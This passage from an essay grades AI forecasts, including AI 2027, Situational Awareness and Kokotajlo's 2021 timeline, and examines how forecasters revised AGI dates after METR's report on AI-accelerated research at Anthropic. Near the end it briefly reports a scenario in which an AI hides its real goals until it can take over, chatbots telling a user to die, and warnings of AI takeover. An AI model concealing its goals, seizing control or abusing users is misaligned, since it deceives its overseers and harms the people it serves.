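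He did worse the further ahead he looked, getting seven of nine claims right for 2022 but seven of 16 for 2024. The evaluator also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), and every clearly wrong claim was rated 3 or higher. When the research firm Arb applied the same scale to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's predictions, they averaged 0.82 points for correctness, though they looked an average of 36 years ahead.

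The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, and other people would have scored some claims differently. The evaluator was especially impressed by the prediction that 2024's models would be no bigger than 2023's, but Collier, interviewing Kokotajlo in 2026, listed it among the misses because companies did train some bigger ones. The evaluator also thought Kokotajlo was badly wrong to say that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 as user growth slowed, while a commenter thought exactly that had happened.

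Kokotajlo's best predictions came from asking what engineers would do next with the technology they already had. Once a model can predict text, he told Collier, the obvious next step is to make it chat, then to let it write notes to itself while it works on a problem, then to have several models call on each other and check each other's work. He called these groups "bureaucracies" (developers now call them agent frameworks) and expected them to matter more than model size by 2025. He also predicted that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to recover training costs of more than $100 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion by the end of that year. His prediction that AI assistants would finally arrive in 2026 looks right. He was too cautious about chatbots, which he expected to have hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026.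 He now puts the number in the billions.

Kokotajlo admits that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years", and some were wrong. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than in the story, and AI mastered the negotiation game Diplomacy three years earlier. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing these exceptions. That is generous, since Kokotajlo got 19 out of 35 right, and Alexander was his co-author by then.

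The clearest misses were outside the technology. Kokotajlo expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but nearly all of them were late and the shortage got worse. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet, with liberals and conservatives using entirely separate systems by 2026. He thinks he extended a trend from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be moderating in favour of the left, and that the trend then stopped. He isn't sure how badly he missed on propaganda, because people who run bot networks don't publish their results.

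Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in *AI 2027* and argues that politics, economics and culture will increasingly decide what happens with AI. If so, Kokotajlo's success from 2021 to 2026 may overstate how well the same method will work from now on. In 2021 he could project computing power by extending a graph, but he could not have predicted that way that Elon Musk would buy Twitter.

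### Two scorecards for *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The 165-page essay is an argument more than a story, but it includes many dates. Its best-known claim is that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", where AGI means models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. In June 2026, exactly two years later, a grader on the Effective Altruism Forum published this scorecard:

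| Claim | Grade in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards trillion-dollar scale | On track, ahead of his projections |
| Open-source AI fades, and secret algorithms protect the American lead | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
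| AI research speeds itself up explosively between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The second grade depends on an audit from June 2025. The forecast's two threefold improvements a year multiply to roughly a tenfold one. The audit found this roughly correct, but individual models were up to a factor of three above or below the trend, or about six months of progress either way. That is a fairly large error for a forecast of only three years.

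An earlier scorecard, from March 2026, had named revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. It used Anthropic's Claude to check the essay against the evidence and Google's Gemini to criticise the result. Aschenbrenner had expected annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest figure Claude could find was $60 billion. One commenter objected that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with three months still to go. The June grader, who also used Claude, agreed that revenue was well behind his forecast.

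Both graders judged the forecast too quickly. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July. The forecast came true almost on schedule if it was about the industry, but it was still wrong if one company had to earn the whole amount, since Anthropic was at about $65 billion in September.

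The verdict on open-source AI also depends on how one reads the claim. Chinese companies have released models that anyone can download, and in June these were three to six months behind the best American ones. A commenter pointed out that the very best models were still proprietary. The June grader replied that the essay's policy advice, which treats model designs as state secrets, makes sense only if rivals can't catch up within months. The grader had also said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the best Chinese models about seven months behind, so the verdict stands.

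No single number fairly summarizes either scorecard. The essay's central argument is that the United States and China will race each other to superintelligence, but one commenter on the March scorecard saw no sign of such a race. The grader agreed that the first version had said too little about this and added a section on it. If the essay is wrong about the race, three "on track" grades for computing power, investment and test scores can't make up for it, because the essay's advice depends on the race.

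### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

*AI 2027* contains more numbers than either of the earlier documents, so its authors could measure how early or late it was. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means reality is moving as fast as the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the story has a leading AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, or a third of the predicted pace.

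Lifland and Kokotajlo found that overall progress was at about 65% of the story's pace, but this figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. They therefore averaged each category first and then combined the categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred the lower figures because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI would be able to do with it.

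The choice greatly affects the dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The table stretches the time since April 2025 to fit each pace.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power to slow, so they put this period at mid-2028 to mid-2030, slightly later than in the 65% row. In July 2026 they added a note saying that the pace was nearer 75%, based on newer data. The ten-point increase equals the gap in February between their headline figure and a plain average of the same 15 predictions.

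The individual items are more informative than the average. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the best score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the prediction "remarkably close", listing the same model at 80% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% by the end of September. The two assessments probably used scores from different test conditions, since Anthropic also published higher scores for runs in which the model made several attempts and submitted the best one. Resolution criteria that specified the test conditions would have settled which scores counted.

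Revenue exceeded the story's predictions, and the gap widened over time. The story predicted $18 billion for the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Todd notes that the story has its leading company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. That was already more than the $55 billion the story predicts for the end of the year.

Time horizons, as measured by METR, were rising at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, which was drawn incorrectly.

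The grade for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software research, was only 17%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial which found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. The AI Futures Project then concluded that AI had helped researchers less at the beginning of 2025 than the story assumed, and that by the end of the year it was helping them about as much as the story had assumed at the start. Suppose the story had started with a speedup of 10%, but the true figure was 3% and rose to 11% during the year. The speedup would have nearly quadrupled, but it would have ended only one percentage point above the story's starting figure.

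By August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which items they included and how they averaged them. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping expired items makes sense for tracking current speed, but the August figures are therefore not directly comparable with February's. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all on the survey measure they chose.

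Lifland and colleagues judged most of the story's descriptive claims about 2025 to be accurate. AI agents appeared, struggled to win over ordinary users, and started to change how programmers work. But the story put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, when the real lead was two months at most. In the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, which hasn't happened. The story's leading company is also secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff by then. Lifland and colleagues doubted that any real company was that secure, given that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet secure against their own AI agents.

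The measure of how much AI speeds up AI progress had been one of the furthest behind *AI 2027*, but in November it moved ahead. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. METR's estimate is rough and covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But this measure matters more than the benchmark scores, because the rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. The February average gave little indication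 that it would rise so quickly.

### Were other forecasters closer?

Although progress ran at 75% of the predicted pace, the prediction compares well with other forecasts. Todd compared forecasts from several groups, and his own, with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He concluded that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve too slowly. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that expected AI to improve too quickly.

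Many of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
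| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion combined revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem by about 2054 | Median AI researcher | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Todd had been more optimistic than most panel members about both. He did better on time horizons, as his prediction of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too optimistic.

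Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last. He sensibly hedged, often forecasting something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misread how benchmark scores rise. An improvement that doubles a model's score from 2% to 4% would also take a model from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

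Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of about 0.86 if the solution holds up. He had thought AI might do well on hard problems with known answers long before it could find anything new.

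In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, that forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though the event came 14 years before the deadline. The score is better than the experts deserve, because a forecast with a distant deadline can score decently while the forecaster is badly wrong about the speed of progress.

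These experts have made similar mistakes before. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, described in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts predicted in 2022 that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but it did so in 2025. The panel has at least responded to the evidence, and by spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

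A group with views closer to Kokotajlo's did much better, at least over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems that Lifland and Jurkovic had used in their model, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%) and too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% against 82%).

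The forecasters did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the survey doesn't support the idea that people who expect AGI soon understand AI better. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still think AGI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

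### Grading the graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, which is a reason for suspicion, but they don't seem to have been lenient. They published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, made one of the lower averages their headline figure, and gave themselves a harsh grade on uplift. The more serious problem is with the multiplier. It measures how quickly the world is moving along the path in their scenario, and they use it to move the remaining events earlier or later. It can't show that an event will never happen. If AI matched the scenario's revenue and benchmark scores but never learned to do research without people, the multiplier would still suggest for years that the scenario was on track.

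A grader's choice of predictions can matter even more than the method. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI, had settled five and marked four as misses, all because AI had done less than predicted. Todd looked at much of the same period and found that people had underestimated AI. Both findings can be right, because loud predictions tend to come from people with something dramatic to announce, while Todd relied mainly on surveys that put the same questions to large groups.

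Fame causes a similar problem. *What 2026 looks like* became famous largely because so much of it came true, and many people must have written timelines in 2021 and 2022 that nobody remembers. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) reviews one of them. It gives "probably D" to the first prediction, that a post written mostly by AI would get at least 30 upvotes on the forum LessWrong in 2022. Kokotajlo had made nearly the same prediction for 2025, with a threshold of 100, and he and Collier agreed that it hadn't come true either. But few people will ever look up how the 2022 timeline did. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* are fairer tests in this respect, because both had large audiences before anyone knew how they would turn out.

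The 35 claims, and the 15, are also weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the successful predictions in all three documents follow from one assumption, that companies would keep spending more on computing power and that AI would keep improving as a result. If that assumption had failed in 2023, Kokotajlo would have been wrong about revenue, agents and assistants together. Getting it right was still an achievement in 2021, when far fewer people believed it, but it is closer to one good judgment than to 19 separate ones.

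Accurate spending forecasts don't guarantee accurate dates, either. A commenter on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quoted Alexander's review of an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. According to the review, she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power they would get for it, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. That error, along with a few smaller ones in the same direction, threw off her date for transformative AI.

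The years graded so far were the easiest to predict. The *AI 2027* team said its forecast was much less certain after 2026. When the scenario came out, one critic expected roughly the same technical progress until the start of 2027, and disagreed only from the point where the story's AI becomes almost as good as the best human research engineers. Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 therefore aren't evidence for Kokotajlo's view over the critic's. When Collier asked how much his record should make her trust *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that the scenario looks fewer years ahead than his 2021 story but includes more large changes in AI.

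The most alarming claim in *AI 2027* may be the hardest to grade. In the story's race ending, the AI hides its real goals until it is powerful enough to act on them. Until then, good behavior would be consistent both with that ending and with there being nothing to fear. *AI 2027* also predicted that by late 2025 AI would no longer do anything as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, unless a user encouraged it. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't decide whether this counted, because users had partly provoked it.

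## How have forecasters handled changing their minds?

A forecaster can move a date back without having changed their mind. Suppose someone thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is 0.8ⁿ, which falls to one half at

*n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1 years.

At the start of 2027 this person's median is early 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI, the same belief gives a median of early 2031, and another year without AGI moves it to early 2032. People who follow only the median will think the forecaster keeps backing down.

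A probability for a fixed deadline is a better check. At the start of 2027 the same person gives AGI a 36% chance by the end of 2028, because 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A year later there are two possibilities. With probability 0.2 AGI has arrived and the figure is 100%. With probability 0.8 it hasn't, one year is left, and the figure is 20%. The average is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36%,

which is where the forecaster started. The same is true of anyone whose beliefs are consistent, since a forecaster who already knew that next year's figure would be higher on average should raise this year's. So nobody should be able to profit by betting on which way an honest forecaster's probabilities will move.

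The changes behind this average are lopsided. Four times out of five the figure falls from 36% to 20%, and one time in five it rises to 100%. Honest forecasters who expect something dramatic soon will therefore appear to be backing down in most years.

### Being "off on timing"

Tetlock went back to some of the experts in his long study after the deadlines for their forecasts had passed, and his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* lists the excuses given by those who had been wrong. Some said that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had interfered. Others said they had almost been right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded. Some said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating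 it. Others said that politics was unpredictable, or that they had only been "off on timing".

Any of these can be true. Tetlock complained that experts used them when they were wrong but seldom admitted that they might have been lucky when they were right. "Off on timing" is especially convenient for forecasts about AI, because AGI can always come later. Hinton used a version of it for his prediction about radiologists.

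The forecaster with the constant 20% chance can also say that AGI may yet come, but this forecaster said in advance how likely a delay was, and lowered the figure for 2028 when 2027 passed without AGI. Someone who gives only a date, misses it and gives another has done neither. Readers need a record of what a forecaster said at each stage to tell the two apart, and few forecasters keep one.

### Eight years of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates

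In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During 2026 they also gave dates for two earlier milestones. An Automated Coder is a coding AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than give it up. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

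| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
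| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The oldest figures are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level machine intelligence a 30% chance by 2040, which Lifland took to mean "something like" a median of 2070. By early 2020 he had raised the probability to 40%, or a median of about 2050. In November of that year he gave a 50% chance by 2030, but for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI. His median has fallen by about forty years since 2018, but it is unclear exactly when most of the fall happened.

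Lifland has also forgotten some of his reasons for changing his dates. In 2021 he had roughly adopted another researcher's dates, and was discounting early forecasts because he thought that people who go into AI safety tend to expect AGI soon. In 2022 he moved his date to 2050, after he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. By January 2024 his date was 2038, and he writes of that change, "I forget exactly why I updated". He doesn't remember why he then moved to 2035 either, but thinks it was partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with earlier dates. The admission is candid but slightly worrying, because he had been guarding against the same influence in 2021.

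From 2025 the reasons are better documented. In July, Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 after correcting the timelines model, and because of METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. In August, Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who had just revised his own forecast. In December the team replaced the old model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post announcing the new one, also used a cruder method, extrapolating revenue. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The team gave this some weight, but nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

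### "Leading AI expert delays timeline"

Newspapers noticed the new model in January 2026. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* wrote that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. The *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post* ran similar stories.

The AI Futures Project found three errors in the coverage. Several articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Most compared the year Kokotajlo had once thought most likely with either a median or the date the new model gives when every input is set to its middle value. That date can be quite different from the median of thousands of simulations. They also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was using Lifland's inputs, as noted in a corner of the page.

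Compared on the same basis, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Counting from 2027 instead of 2028 makes the delay a year longer, and using Lifland's inputs makes it longer still. *Inc* was also wrong about the story, whose darker ending comes in 2030.

The authors accepted some of the blame, conceding that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They also switched the website to Kokotajlo's inputs. But the newspapers were right about the direction, and a headline based on a correct reading of the statistics could still have used the word "delays". Kokotajlo expected AGI later than he had in April 2025, and Lifland, whose forecast was 2035, expected it much later.

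### Three moves in the other direction

On 2 April, less than three months after the headlines, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder and the team's medians for AGI all moved about a year and a half earlier. New models had kept to the faster trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

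He also lowered his estimate of how good an Automated Coder has to be. He had thought it would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but he now said one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. Part of the revision therefore came from public measurements and part from his own impression of a new model. The April update lists the two separately, so readers can accept one without the other.

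In August Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates "haven't changed much", only becoming slightly earlier. That understates the change in Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, which had moved from mid-2028 in the April forecast to November 2027. Measured from August, his expected wait had fallen from about 22 months to 15. The team also announced that its forecasts now assumed AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. Previously some of the team had allowed for a deliberate slowdown and others hadn't, so part of the change since April may have come from answering a different question.

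The August forecast also had a new basis. The forecasters had always argued about what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, so they turned to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the speedup at 2, guessed that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model, in which progress accelerates, gives an earlier date.

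The forecasters estimated dates using three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, and got similar results. They said this made them somewhat more confident, though they admitted they might have subconsciously picked inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Within three months they had evidence that all three methods underestimated the pace of progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

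The evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data, including results for unreleased models.

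Their main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Before October 2025, Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year on it. Afterwards they gained about 29 a year, 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was only 1.4. That could mean the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

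The AI Futures Project got its figure of 1.7 for AI's own contribution by combining the 1.9 with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). With the 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives about 1.3. The 80% is the least certain of these numbers, and readers can't check it because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

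Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Even the boldest version of their model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance, so they kept only the simulations that had produced one. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months away. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied that AI's contribution was growing more slowly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These were based on Anthropic's progress, how much of its research AI had automated,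 and how much faster its staff said they worked.

Keeping only the simulations that match the result makes sense if the model is basically right and one of its rarer cases has happened. But a result that had only a 4% chance under the model is also a reason to doubt the model, and its rare cases may then be as unreliable as its common ones. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that their work might contain errors. The range of estimates from the simpler methods is probably a better guide than the February estimate.

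They titled the post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", again giving a year without a probability despite the consequences of doing so in the title of *AI 2027*.

### What the critics said

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but became less and less comfortable with it and changed position within weeks (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026).

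One of Tadepalli's objections is that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the main cause, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done will want to give them more computing power for experiments, so Anthropic probably did. According to a model of Greenblatt's, doubling the growth rate of experimental computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else. Defenders of the 1.7 figure could answer that Anthropic bought the extra computing power because of AI, but a speedup that depends on buying more chips each year is less likely to lead to runaway progress.

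Tadepalli also distrusts employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees had reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should fire 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. This implies that the AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison isn't perfect, since the older model was also useful, but people are probably more careful when asked what they would give up.

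For the date of AGI, the most important objection is that METR measured only AI research. Many people who expect AGI late think an AI that excels at research will still lack data about the rest of the world, and METR's findings at Anthropic are not evidence either way. The November forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher therefore has much better support than the one for AGI.

Mowshowitz disagreed with the forecast by a smaller margin. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. His stronger objection was that the report should not have surprised anyone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speedup of at least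 1.5, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He thought people who made big revisions in November were mostly making ones they should have made months before.

If Mowshowitz is right, the revisions were predictable and so fail the test at the start of this section. Tadepalli suspects the opposite fault and calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks that autumn, apparently without the same internal acceleration. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI's help with research isn't yet decisive. Forecasters who shift their dates by a year because of METR's report should also adjust them at least a little for DeepMind's results.

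### Others who revised

In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported on experts who now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The admission in the headline is not one of the excuses Tetlock listed. Mowshowitz collected several such revisions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo had once wished that Paul Christiano's "tales of doom" included dates, and Christiano now said AI might take over within six to twelve months.

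Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She also concluded that a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. Much of the discussion that followed left out that condition.

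Greenblatt's record is useful because he explained his revisions in both years. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because the unusually fast progress he had thought quite plausible for 2025 hadn't happened. He thought automation before 2028 would now probably require a large break in the trend. He also considered whether the steady trend, by becoming easier to trust, should raise his probability for 2033, and decided that on balance it shouldn't. He was right to treat the two deadlines separately, since the same news can make AGI less likely soon but more likely eventually.

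METR dates the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, within months of that post. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. His 2025 reasoning still looks sound, because he had said what would prove the later dates wrong, and something like it then happened.

### Were the revisions honest?

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later, if "2028" means the middle of that year. Nine months passing without AGI would push the median back nine months for a forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI, but less for Kokotajlo, because he had hardly expected AGI in 2025. Most of the shift was therefore a change of mind, and he gave reasons for it at the time.

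Since 2018 he has moved his dates earlier four times in a row, then later four times, then earlier three times. That is only two changes of direction in ten opportunities. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of two or fewer changes would have been about 5%. This suggests that he reacts to news too slowly and has to catch up over several revisions, as most of Tetlock's experts did. The evidence is weak, because some of the eleven moves are tiny, a median naturally drifts later when nothing happens, and Lifland chose which old statements to count.

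The size of the 2026 reversal is less suspicious than it looks. In the spring, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance of AGI by January 2029, and by November the team's lowest figure for a deadline a year earlier was 35%. An honest forecaster's later probabilities must average out to the starting figure, so the chance that a probability ever doubles is at most one half. But doubling isn't rare, and a forecaster whose 28% never came near 56% would be ignoring a lot of news.

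The way Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their dates is harder to excuse. They work on the same model, and from mid-2025 they moved their dates in the same direction at about the same time, but stayed about two years apart or more. When a reader pointed out in August that their dates weren't converging, Lifland called this somewhat concerning and a colleague admitted to increasing angst. In November, one report by an outside organisation made their dates converge within a few days. Either the report settled something that years of discussion hadn't, or one of them had been too stubborn before, or one of them gave way too easily.

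They have mostly avoided Tetlock's excuses. When progress was slower than in their scenario, they said so, and in November they reported how low a probability their own model had given the result. News organisations still treated the revision as a reversal. The Chinese site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026; roughly, "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), quoted Kokotajlo as feeling frightened, sad and angry about the new forecast. Its article was more careful than most of the January coverage and warned readers that METR's 80% was a guess.

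If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, people will remember the scenario's title and forget that in January 2026 its lead author's median forecast for AGI was nearly 2031. A fair score would average every forecast he published, weighted by how long he held it, so the months when he thought 2027 unlikely would lower his score.

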